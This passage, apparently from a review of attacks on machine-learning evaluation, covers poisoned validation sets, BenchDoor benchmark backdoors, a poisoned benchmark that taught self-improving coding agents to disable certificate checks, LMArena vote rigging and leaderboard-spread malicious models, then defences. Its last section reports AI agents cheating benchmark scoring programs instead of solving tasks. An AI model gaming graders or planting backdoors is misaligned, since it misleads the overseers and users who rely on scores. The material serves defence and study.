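| More energy, simulated | 1.24 | 1.01 | not measured |
| More active units | 6.29 | 1.03 | 0.63, 0.81 |

The attack worked well on MNIST but was much less reliable elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 it increased the loss by only 12% or 18% and barely changed energy use. On Speech Commands, attempts to get a slower model chosen led to one that ran about 20% faster. The preprint reports an average increase in running time of 83%, but this is due entirely to MNIST. In the other four cases, the chosen model was 16% faster on average. Pajola and colleagues leave these averages out of the 2026 version.

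Even the MNIST result may not show that the attack can target a particular property. According to the preprint, the attacker got the same model whichever aim she pursued, and that model may never have learned anything. If the loss is cross-entropy, a network that gives each of the ten digits equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30. That is 21.27 times a loss of 0.108, a plausible figure for a good small network on MNIST. On meaningless pictures, the equal-probability network would have a lower loss than networks that give high probability to wrong digits. Deep, slow networks are also the most likely to fail in training, so the attack may simply have favoured failed networks.

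Pajola and colleagues write that the attack had a negligible effect on how well the chosen models classify, except when the aim was worse generalisation. This is hard to reconcile with the MNIST results, because the slow model and the badly generalising one were the same model.

The two types of attacker get similar results. The weaker, "black-box" attacker still has the training and validation data and knows the candidates' architectures, so she can train her own copies and use them to design the false items. Petrucci and colleagues did not test an attacker without this information.

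They tested attackers who replaced only part of the validation set, and found no clear advantage in replacing all of it. The smallest share they tried was 10%, about twenty times the share the label-flipping attacker needed in our example. They did not try flipping labels, which would leave every picture looking normal. They suggest that software for detecting unusual inputs might catch the generated items, but did not test any defence.

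The experiments also used only fixed validation sets. The preprint concludes that the attack does not depend on the validation method, but the 2026 version leaves cross-validation to future work. In cross-validation, the developer splits the data into several parts and uses each part once for validation while the models train on the others. The models would therefore also train on most of the false items. This might weaken the attack, if the models learn to handle those items, or it might damage the models themselves.

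### What a clean test set would reveal

A model as bad as the one chosen on MNIST would stand out immediately on the separate test set if the attacker has not altered it.

Smaller losses are harder to notice because developers often test only the winning model. In the example with 51 flipped labels, B would score about 91.5% on a clean test set after scoring 92.01% in validation. A drop of half a point looks normal, since the winner's validation score tends to overstate its accuracy anyway. The developer would have to test A as well to find out that it was better.

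A slow model can pass even this check. The test set measures how often a model is right, and a slow model may be right as often as a fast one, so its score can be both high and accurate. An attacker who wants a slow model to win can also look for one that is just behind the leader. If the gap is 0.2 percentage points and no other model is close, she needs to flip just over 0.1% of the labels. The developer would notice the problem only by timing the candidates, and could prevent it by rejecting any that exceed a time limit before comparing their accuracy. The same applies to models that use too much energy.

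## How can published benchmarks and leaderboards be attacked?

A doctored public benchmark can mislead everyone who compares models by it, whereas a doctored validation set misleads the developer who uses it. It can also affect what those models learn, because developers look for training data that will raise their scores. Many train on the examples published alongside a benchmark or on separate datasets made to improve scores, and news reports have accused some of training on the test questions. People who never run the test also use leaderboards, which publish the resulting rankings, to choose which models to download.

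### Benchmarks that plant a backdoor

The BenchDoor attack from the first section, which Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, exploits this search for higher scores. An ordinary backdoor attack only has to leave a model's normal performance unchanged, but BenchDoor must also raise the benchmark score. It works only if the developer trains on data the attacker supplied or material derived from it.

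The study covers five scenarios, four of which involve an altered test set, and tests each on three tasks: multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging the sentiment of tweets, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. It uses two small language models, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B, with roughly three and four billion parameters. The attacker poisoned 5% of the items in the first task, 10% in the second and 2% in the third. In the tweet task, for example, the poisoned items were tweets about AI labelled negative whatever their real tone.

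| What the attacker alters | What the developer trains on | Test set altered? | Gain in score (points) | Hidden trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Those training data | No | 2.3–37.3 | 91.7–100% |
| Test set | The test items | Yes | 19.4–53.2 | 87.3–100% |
| Test set | New items that a language model wrote from the test items | Yes | 19.2–42.8 | 94.3–100% |
| Test set | The same, minus any too similar to the test items | Yes | 17.5–42.1 | 90.3–100% |
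| Training data and test set | The training data | Yes, to reward a planted shortcut | 14.8–46.8 | 82.3–100% |

The score rose in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario, and the trigger worked on 82.33% to 100% of new inputs that contained it.

A test set that contains poisoned items can also give higher scores to models that have the backdoor. In the multiple-choice task, 5% of the official answers were wrong answers chosen by the attacker. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score 95%, but the two models trained directly on the test items scored 98.98% and 99.80%. In the third task, the backdoor instead lowered models' scores by making them refuse harmless questions.

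In the last scenario, the poisoned training items do not appear in the test set, but the attacker puts the same cue in both datasets, so a model can learn it in training and exploit it on the test. On the multiple-choice task, this raised scores by 36 and 44 points, compared with 2 and 4 on the unaltered test, so most of the gain probably came from the shortcut. A developer who kept training and test data strictly separate would still be misled by the scores.

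Rewriting the test items didn't remove a backdoor trigger that was part of their meaning or format. When language models paraphrased the questions, they kept the style of the answer labels every time and the topic of AI at least 99.58% of the time. They removed all the rare words and almost all the invisible characters, so an attack that relied on those would have failed.

The gains are weaker evidence that developers would adopt the data. For the first two tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the model trained on poisoned data with one that had no further training. Honest data for the same task might have raised scores just as much, so a developer might have had no reason to prefer the poisoned data. They did not measure adoption, and they ran each configuration only once. The attack was also much less effective with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse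 answers. Scores still rose, but the trigger worked at most 30% of the time.

### Benchmarks that change a coding agent

Some AI agents improve themselves by studying their own benchmark results, so using a benchmark only for evaluation no longer protects them from poisoning. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, September 2026) tested whether a poisoned benchmark could teach such agents to write insecure code. Kohno also co-wrote the BenchDoor paper. The title refers to a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson described a compiler that puts a backdoor into other programs and into every new version of itself.

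The three agents were research systems called the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents. Each agent runs on a fixed language model. It attempts the benchmark tasks, examines the record of what went wrong, rewrites the tools or instructions around the model and tries again.

Roesner and Kohno first considered five kinds of vulnerability: a missing access check, unsafe execution of text as code, an incomplete check of web redirects, a disabled certificate check and a secret keyword that releases data. They dropped the first three after early trials, and the keyword rarely worked, so most of the results concern the disabled certificate check. A certificate check confirms that a program is connected to the real website rather than an impostor.

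The poisoned benchmark had five tasks that required fetching a web page. The test servers presented certificates that no recognised authority had signed, so a program could pass only by turning off certificate checking. This is sometimes legitimate, for instance on a company's internal network, and nothing in the benchmark openly rewarded insecure code. The agents learned from these tasks to turn off the check as a general rule. The table shows how often they then did so in ten new tasks, each attempted three times, where secure code would have worked.

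| Agent | Language model | Insecure solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |

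Agents that had evolved on a version of the benchmark with valid certificates wrote no insecure solutions.

The first agent's original instructions told it to look for general improvements rather than fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never built the kind of tool that the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno rewrote those instructions to encourage reusable code. A real attacker who controls only the benchmark could not make this change, so the results for this agent show what might happen to a similar system with different instructions. SICA and Hyperagents needed no such change, although the researchers repaired a flaw that let Hyperagents find the answer key.

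The habit carried over to tasks that used the web only incidentally, such as installing a package or looking up a city's coordinates. The contaminated agents wrote insecure code in 13 to 15 of 15 attempts when the task mentioned a secure connection, and in 10 to 15 when only the web address indicated one. SICA's review committee of three language-model judges did not block the change. In one run, the agent described the new rule as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the rule stayed in place.

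The contamination was also hard to remove. After further evolution on the clean benchmark, the three agents still wrote insecure code in 28, 30 and 30 out of 30 attempts each. A general security benchmark with an added certificate task gave similar counts of 27, 30 and 30. Only a benchmark designed to counter this poison reduced the counts much, to 8, 0 and 0, and even then only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely.

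Two more poisoned benchmarks, based on what had worked in the first, partly succeeded. One made the agents skip a digital signature check in 43, 15 and 35 of 48 attempts. The other led to unsafe loading of configuration files.

These experiments show that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed. Each setting had only one or two runs, and every task in the benchmark pushed towards the same vulnerability. A real attacker would probably hide a few poisoned tasks among many ordinary ones, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether the attack would still work then. The influence of the language model is also hard to separate from that of the agent around it. With Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, the attack failed in one agent and succeeded in the other two.

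### Rankings made of votes

On some leaderboards, visitors' votes take the place of test items. The best known is LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models they were. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

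where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two models. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. Since the votes are the evaluation data, false votes amount to a test-set attack.

The attacker has to know which answer came from the model she wants to promote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that, given a suitable prompt, a simple classifier based on word counts could tell a chosen model's answers from those of others with over 95% accuracy. The researchers then used the site's past votes, about 1.7 million, to simulate an attacker who voted for her model whenever she recognised it and otherwise abstained.

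Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. Raising the lowest-ranked model four places took only 381, partly because it had received fewer votes. Each of the 129 models appears in only about one pairing in 65, so the attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast the 696 votes and 206,000 to cast the 3,127. On an unprotected leaderboard, the attacker's main expense would have been about $440 to build the classifier.

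She can waste fewer prompts by also voting when her model is absent. The site fits all the scores together, so a vote against a close rival helps her model too. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on the same kind of data. With 20,000 rigged votes and full knowledge of which models were answering, voting only when the target model appeared raised it by about 4 places on average, and voting on every pairing raised it by about 10.

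More realistic conditions reduced the gain. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to guess the models' identities. The four models she promoted rose about 5 places on average if she could use the past votes and about 3 if she knew only the published scores. They started between 11th and 21st place, so this test provides little evidence about the contest for first.

### Attacks with honest votes

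A ranking can also be wrong when every vote is sincere. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility and vote rigging, using about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. It starts from a known weakness of the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats. Earlier work had shown that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly follows the same rule.

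If a leaderboard ranks models by total wins, someone can reverse the order of two models by entering a copy of a third, without faking any votes or changing either model. Suppose voters compare each pair of four models 100 times. Model A wins 45 times against B, 90 against C and 50 against D, for a total of 185. Model B wins 55 times against A, 60 against C and 80 against D, for a total of 195, so B ranks higher. Then someone enters a second copy of C. If the copy performs like the original, A gains 90 wins and B gains 60, so A leads by 275 to 255.

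Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic nomination. Adding ten copies of the model that helped most raised other models by up to 15 places, though gains of 1 to 7 were more common. In strategic prompting, the attacker submits many prompts of a kind that her model handles well and then votes honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place through prompts in Hungarian. Combining the two strategies raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models gained more than ten.

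The results for prompting may be too high. The researchers inserted up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in the language that suited the model best, rather than collecting new votes. A language needed at least 20 votes to qualify. With only 20, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so its lead in the best of some 40 languages will often be partly luck. An attacker who submitted new prompts in that language could not reproduce the part due to luck.

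The same study found that false votes amounting to less than 2% of all votes were usually enough to raise a model two or three places, and that up to 10% could raise one by as many as 20 places. The main results assume that the attacker can recognise the models. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. LMArena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Its specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the study's dataset, so attacking them would take far fewer false votes.

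### How few votes decide first place

Which model ranks first can depend on far fewer votes than these attacks used. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm that the top-ranked model changed.

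| Ranking | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

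In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, the second-placed model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one vote and 45th in the other. Such an upset lowers a model's score more than a loss to an equal opponent would, because the Bradley–Terry method sets each model's score so that its expected number of wins equals its actual number. A loss to an equal opponent leaves a model half a win short of expectation, while a loss to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time leaves it 0.95 of a win short.

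The swap itself matters little, because the two models were versions of GPT-4 released a few months apart and their scores must have been almost equal. An outsider also could not delete other people's votes. The finding is more useful as a warning that first place in a ranking can be close to random even after tens of thousands of votes.

MT-bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues think this is because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions, whereas the arenas rely on whatever visitors ask. But MT-bench compares only six models, so a wider gap between first and second place may explain part of the difference.

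### Leaderboards as a way to spread malicious models

An attacker may want a high rank so that people will download a model with a hidden behaviour. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari et al., 2025) points out that researchers who study backdoors seldom ask how a bad model would reach its victims. One route is through modified copies of well-known models, which accounted for more than a third of the downloads of text-generating models from Hugging Face in the month examined. In May 2025, a compressed version of a Microsoft model, uploaded by a private individual, got 304,000 downloads, nearly as many as the original's 316,000.

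Half of the 24 leaderboards the study surveyed both published their evaluation material and accepted outside submissions. The study's method, TrojanClimb, starts with a good public model and trains it to behave badly in certain situations while keeping its general ability. Where the test questions are public, the attacker also trains the model on them, a practice known as contamination.

| Type of model | Hidden behaviour | How often it appears, before and after | Rank, before and after |
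|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Prefers negative documents about a brand | 18.2%, 97.7% | 57, 26 |
| Document search | Prefers documents with a certain web address | 18.5%, 93.5% | 57, 34 |
| Text | Adds a phishing link to product reviews | 0%, 89.9% | 59, 27 |
| Text | Gives children's poems a US theme | 0%, 83.0% | 59, 39 |
| Speech | Sounds sleepy when naming a brand | 16.9%, 98.7% | 15, 20 |
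| Images | Adds a brand's logo to pictures of boys | 0.9%, 96.9% | 6, 4 |

The speech benchmark did not disclose its recordings, so the attacker could not train on them, and the speech model fell five places. The researchers compiled the image ranking themselves, and the poisoned model's rank fell slightly on a second measure, picture quality. The hidden behaviour also helps the attacker on leaderboards with votes, because it lets her recognise her own model. In simulated arenas, she identified her model almost without error.

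Suri and colleagues did not submit any of these models. They calculated the rank each would have reached, but did not test whether anyone would download a model in 27th or 39th place. The least certain part of their argument is therefore that a better rank would lead to wide use.

### Documented incidents

The researchers ran all of the attacks above in simulations or on their own copies of the systems. They told Chatbot Arena about the two vote-rigging attacks in August and September 2024. In a note published with the first study in January 2025, the operator said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its ranking. It already used measures such as bot detection and worked with the researchers on more. The note is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because careful rigging is hard to detect. When Min and colleagues had the attacker cast about a fifth of her votes normally, a detector's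 accuracy fell to 20%, and she lost less than 15% of her gain in rank.

In the best-known real incident, which involved no false votes, Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 model on LMArena, where it came second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it openly, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. The public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had liked. LMArena said Meta had tuned its entry to appeal to voters, and it tightened its rules.

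A second dispute is about private testing. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, found that some companies could try several unreleased versions of a model on LMArena and publish only the best result. In its simulations, testing ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of that size would require the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. The gain would be much smaller if the versions were nearly alike. The study also counted 205 models that had disappeared from the ranking without notice, although the site had officially retired only 47.

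Private tests are common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 of them, alongside over 400 public models. It is less clear how much private tests distort the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues describe the extent of the problem as debated, and The Decoder notes that Cohere, which led the study, sells its own models and may be at a disadvantage on the platform.

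## How can evaluators protect their test data?

Each measure that protects test data is an explicit defence action in the sense of the 2017 paper, because it prevents the attacker from making some alterations. In the futures markets, verifying one price removed most of the possible damage, but verifying one item in a test of 10,000 scored by accuracy removes almost none, because each item counts for a ten-thousandth of the score. Inspecting a sample of test items is useful mainly because finding one altered item shows that somebody may have tampered with the file. The evaluator can then check the whole file or use another one.

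### How many items to inspect

Suppose an attacker has altered m of a test's n items and the evaluator checks k items at random. The probability that the evaluator misses every altered item is

C(n − m, k) / C(n, k) ≈ (1 − k/n)^m

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The approximation holds because each altered item has a chance of 1 − k/n of staying outside the sample, and all m have to stay outside. With 51 flipped labels among 10,000, as in the two-model example, about 570 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Unless m is very small, roughly 3n/m checks are enough.

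The evaluator can avoid most of this work by sampling only from the 800 pictures on which the two models disagree. A false label can change the gap between the models' accuracies only on these pictures, and the evaluator can find them by comparing the models' answers, without trusting any label. About 45 checks then give the same 95% chance. If B scored higher, the evaluator can sample only from the 401 pictures where B alone was marked correct, which takes about 22 checks.

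The evaluator doesn't know how many labels are false, but can use the winner's lead to work out the fewest that would make its win undeserved. Each flipped label changes the gap by two, so if B leads by 100 pictures without deserving to, at least 50 of its marks must be false. If B alone got a mark on 450 pictures, checking 25 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding a false one. If B leads by only two, a single false label could explain the lead, and the evaluator would have to check nearly all 450 for the same chance of finding it. Election officials use the same reasoning in risk-limiting audits, where they recount a small sample of paper ballots if the winner's margin is wide and may have to recount all of them if it is narrow.

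This shortcut works only when the evaluator is choosing between two models by accuracy. If the evaluator also wants to publish B's score, false labels also matter on pictures where the models agree. If the evaluator compares the models by cross-entropy, a false label can change the ranking even where both models give the same answer, because their confidence may differ. With dozens of candidates, false labels may push the best model well below second place. The evaluator then has to consider every picture on which any candidate disagrees with the winner, and that may be most of the set.

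Ordinary label errors are a bigger problem. If 12% of the labels were already wrong, as in ImageNet, a sample of 45 would contain about five errors even without an attack, so the evaluator would have to find out whether the errors favour B. If an attacker also flipped 51 correct labels, about 23% of the marks that only B got would be false, compared with 14% of those that only A got. Telling these rates apart takes hundreds of checks, so the evaluator might as well relabel all 800 disputed pictures.

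An inspector can't detect some alterations by looking at the test set alone. If the attacker deletes 101 pictures that only A got right, B wins and every remaining label is correct. She can also change the pictures slightly, as Tao and colleagues did. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested in *META-SIFT* whether people could pick out clean pictures from a poisoned training set. People spotted most changed labels, but when the attacker had changed only the pictures, the ones they chose as clean were hardly cleaner than a random selection. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* that the 48 professional annotators involved missed over 86% of these altered pictures. Looking at more pictures would not help much; the inspector needs a copy from the original source to compare them with.

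### Fingerprints and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called its fingerprint. Changing one label or deleting one picture gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. If the publisher posts the fingerprint, anyone who downloads the dataset can recompute it and check that the two match. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and the fingerprint, so the publisher should also sign the fingerprint with a secret key. Users can then check the signature with the matching public key, which they must get from another source.

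Signing a cryptographic hash of the test set lets evaluators detect any later alteration, even one a person could not see, and takes almost no effort. The support for this method comes from the mathematics of hash functions and their long use in distributing software, not from experiments with test data. It seems especially worthwhile for the ready-made splits that hundreds of projects download from public platforms.

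Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the content behind an address can change. Han and colleagues cite a study which found that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of one such list, LAION-400M, by buying expired web domains. If the list also recorded a fingerprint for each picture, a downloader could reject any pictures the attacker had replaced, but would also reject harmless copies that a website had resized.

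A signature proves who published a file but not that the labels are right. It doesn't help against a BenchDoor attack in which the publisher is the attacker, or against vote rigging, where the false data arrive as new votes. Any correction changes the file's fingerprint, so the publisher has to number the versions, keep the old ones and list what changed. Other people can then recompute the ranking with and without each change, which would expose a set of corrections that are all accurate but all favour one model.

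### Small trusted sets

If nobody can vouch for the original file, an evaluator may still be able to verify a few hundred items thoroughly and choose the model on those alone. An attacker who cannot alter these items cannot influence the choice, but the smaller sample leaves more to chance. In the two-model example, a trusted set of 500 random pictures would contain about 40 disputed ones, and A would lead by five on average. B would come out ahead about 19% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a trusted set of 5,000. However, B is only one point worse than A, and even with the small set, the evaluator would almost never choose a model that was ten points worse.

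Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, found that a small trusted set also helps when somebody has poisoned the training data. They used it to set the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that limits how much a few training examples can influence a model. In symbols, they chose the strength λ that solves

minimise L(w*, trusted set), where w* minimises L(w, training set) + λ × penalty(w)

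The attacker replaced up to 35% of 5,000 training examples, and the trusted set had 500 examples, or 1,000 in one of the three tasks. For a simple linear classifier, the error rose steeply if the developer used no regularisation or had fixed its strength on clean data before the attack. The error rose only moderately when the developer used the trusted set to choose the strength, because the chosen strength increased with the amount of poison. Strong fixed regularisation resisted the attack about as well but made the model less accurate when there was no attack.

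A larger trusted set did not always help, because the attacker in these tests could read it, and more data also helped her design better poison. The method also depends on the trusted set being clean and representative, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume. An attacker who could alter the set could presumably remove the protection by getting the developer to choose no regularisation. Cross-validation cannot replace the trusted set, since it takes its validation items from the same poisoned data.

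In a 2022 study, Zeng and colleagues tested five defences that rely on a trusted set to counter training-set poisoning, and showed how much a few altered items in that set can matter.

| What the defence does | Altered items in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Altered trusted set | Guessing or no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds poisoned pictures | 1 of 100 | Share found | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
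| Detects models with a backdoor | 10 of 1,000 | Area under the ROC curve | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Removes a backdoor (Neural Cleanse) | 30 of 1,000 | How often the trigger still works | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| Removes a backdoor (I-BAU) | 8 of 1,000 | How often the trigger still works | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
| Trains despite false labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

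By the paper's own figures, only one of the five methods declined dramatically with less than 1% of the trusted set altered, although the paper summarises the overall result that way. Two others failed at exactly 1% and one at 3%, while the last kept more than half of its benefit with a fifth of the set altered. How pure a trusted set has to be therefore depends a lot on how the evaluator uses it.

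Han and colleagues use the altered items found by careful inspection to detect others. Their method scores each unverified picture by averaging the verdicts on the verified pictures (1 for poisoned, 0 for clean), with more weight on those that resemble it. On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned training pictures, it found at least 480 in each test against three kinds of attack on a single target picture. It discarded less than 2% of the training data, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. A handful of verified poisoned examples made a substantial difference, but they are hard to find. With 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000, an inspector who recognised every one would need about 500 random checks to find five.

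These experiments test ways to protect training data. The methods may be less useful for evaluation data, where an attacker can succeed with simple label flips on half a percent of the items. Small trusted sets also tend to contain few unusual cases. *Like Oil and Water*, a 2025 paper on the conflict between resisting poisoning and treating minority groups well, hypothesises that defences built on such sets will discard honest but uncommon examples. It proposes choosing the trusted items so that every group is well represented.

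### Several test sets or a secret one

An evaluator who has several test sets from different sources can make an attack harder by using the median result. Suppose model A truly leads model B by one point on each of three sets, and an attacker who controls one of them gives B a 20-point lead there. B now leads by six points on average, but A still leads by one point on the median. The attacker would have to corrupt two sets to change the choice. With no attack, an evaluator using the median of three sets of 3,333 pictures each would choose A more than 99.8% of the time, so the method loses little accuracy. The main expense is collecting and labelling the extra data.

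The sets must be independent, meaning that no one person could have altered two of them. Splitting one downloaded file into three parts does not make the parts independent. Land noted that developers often copy labels from older benchmarks into new ones, so even separate benchmarks may not be independent. The table compares this defence with the two earlier ones.

| Alteration | Inspecting a sample | Checking a signature | Comparing independent sets |
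|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, after signing | Usually detects it | Detects it | Limits the harm |
| Flipped labels, before signing | Usually detects it | No help | Limits the harm |
| Slightly changed pictures, after signing | Little help | Detects it | Limits the harm |
| Deleted items, after signing | No help | Detects it | Limits the harm |

Evaluators can also keep the test secret. An attacker who cannot read the items can neither work out which labels to flip nor train a model on the questions. Of the malicious models in the previous section, only the speech model fell in the rankings, and its benchmark kept the recordings private.

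Keeping a test secret doesn't stop the people who hold it from misusing it, and it prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Wu and colleagues, in their BenchDoor paper, give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark with hidden questions. Its creator, Epoch AI, didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it until after OpenAI had announced its results on it. Epoch AI later found errors in some of the questions during an internal review. If the test had been public, outsiders might have found those errors first, as they did with ImageNet and the database-query benchmarks.

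Evaluators who keep a test set private can recover some outside scrutiny by letting experts check a random sample in confidence and by releasing questions once they are retired. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the test beforehand would also let people confirm later that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

Evaluators can also replace the questions regularly, so that a leaked or doctored set soon goes out of use. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recommend this for tests of AI agents on computer-security tasks. They compare it to updating the basket of goods in a consumer price index as people's purchases change. They also suggest keeping a stable set of tasks alongside the changing one, because scores from different rounds are hard to compare. AI systems could write the new tasks cheaply, but those tasks might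 share the blind spots of the models under test. Evaluators also need to inspect each new round of tasks.

### Proof that a score is genuine

When the test or the model is secret, readers cannot repeat the evaluation, so they have to trust that whoever ran it used the right model and the right questions. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, published in 2025, uses the term "verifiable testing" for evidence that a score came from the declared test set, a model fixed in advance and a specified procedure.

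One way to produce such evidence is with sealed hardware, a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the test questions and scoring code to the sealed hardware in encrypted form, and the developer does the same with the model.
2. The hardware computes the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, then runs the test.
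3. It signs a statement that links these fingerprints to the score, and the statement goes into a public log.
4. People who later use the model in similar hardware can confirm that it is the one in the log.

Neither side can see the other's secrets or swap the model or the questions unnoticed. The main cost is computing. With a small Llama model, processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the sealed hardware, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper's introduction says that the sealed test costs 21.7 times as much as one on a graphics processor, but that ratio compares the two unsealed set-ups, and the correct figure is about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with their own sealed mode could reduce the overhead to about five times.

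The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version correctly answered 51.4% of a set of knowledge questions, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version. A certificate for the compressed model is therefore weak evidence of the full model's exact performance.

Users of sealed hardware have to trust its manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving mathematically that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing anything about the secret inputs. *ZK-SR117*, a 2026 proposal for supervising banks, credits South and colleagues with showing that a developer can prove a model's accuracy this way without disclosing the model. The method is still too slow for the largest models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, also from 2026, considers it impractical for routine use with language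 models of tens of billions of parameters and favours sealed hardware for now.

Both methods certify the calculation but not the quality of the test. A doctored validation set with 51 flipped labels would still produce a valid certificate for the wrong winner. A developer could also certify ten versions of a model and advertise only the best score. Readers could discover this if the public log recorded every run and showed which runs belonged to the same developer.

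### When the tested agent can reach the scoring code

Many newer tests give an AI agent a computer and a task, such as repairing a program, and use a scoring program to check the result. If the agent can access the scoring program or the files it relies on, it may get a high score by tampering with the evaluation instead of doing the task. This makes the agent a possible attacker, and signing the test questions does not prevent this kind of tampering.

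*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an automated benchmark auditor released in May 2026. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code, searches for eight kinds of flaw and tries to build a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten widely used benchmarks, and its exploits earned nearly full marks on nine of them without solving a single task. The most important flaws were poor separation between the agent and the scoring program, and scoring programs that relied on results the agent could have altered.

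Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On four of the better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair cut the share from near 100% to under 10%. Two of these reached zero, meaning that BenchJack found no further exploits, though some may remain. Repeated repair may not work as well on the other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues concluded that patches are easy to get around when the agent and the scoring program run in the same process, and that such benchmarks need a new design.

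The same paper includes a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark designers. One of the easiest checks is to submit empty answers to every task, since any task that gives them points is flawed.

BenchJack could read the scoring code, which many real agents cannot. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat but showed them only the task. The models cheated successfully on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). On Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark, the number rose from 13 to 47 of 89 tasks. Both papers report exactly 3,632 successful cheating runs, so the increase probably comes from a different way of counting tasks rather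 than from new weaknesses.

Both papers also automate the repairs. One AI agent attacks the scoring program, a second repairs it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that the repair still allows legitimate solutions. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the third agent with a single stored solution to save money, the repairs also blocked a legitimate way of loading code. The method reduced the success rate of already public exploits from 62% to 0% on one benchmark, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench.

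The follow-up study first moves the scoring program to a separate environment and copies in only the files the agent was supposed to produce. It then runs the rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model. The table shows how often a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, could still cheat on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| What the attacking agent knows | Original test | After separation | After separation and repairs |
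|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
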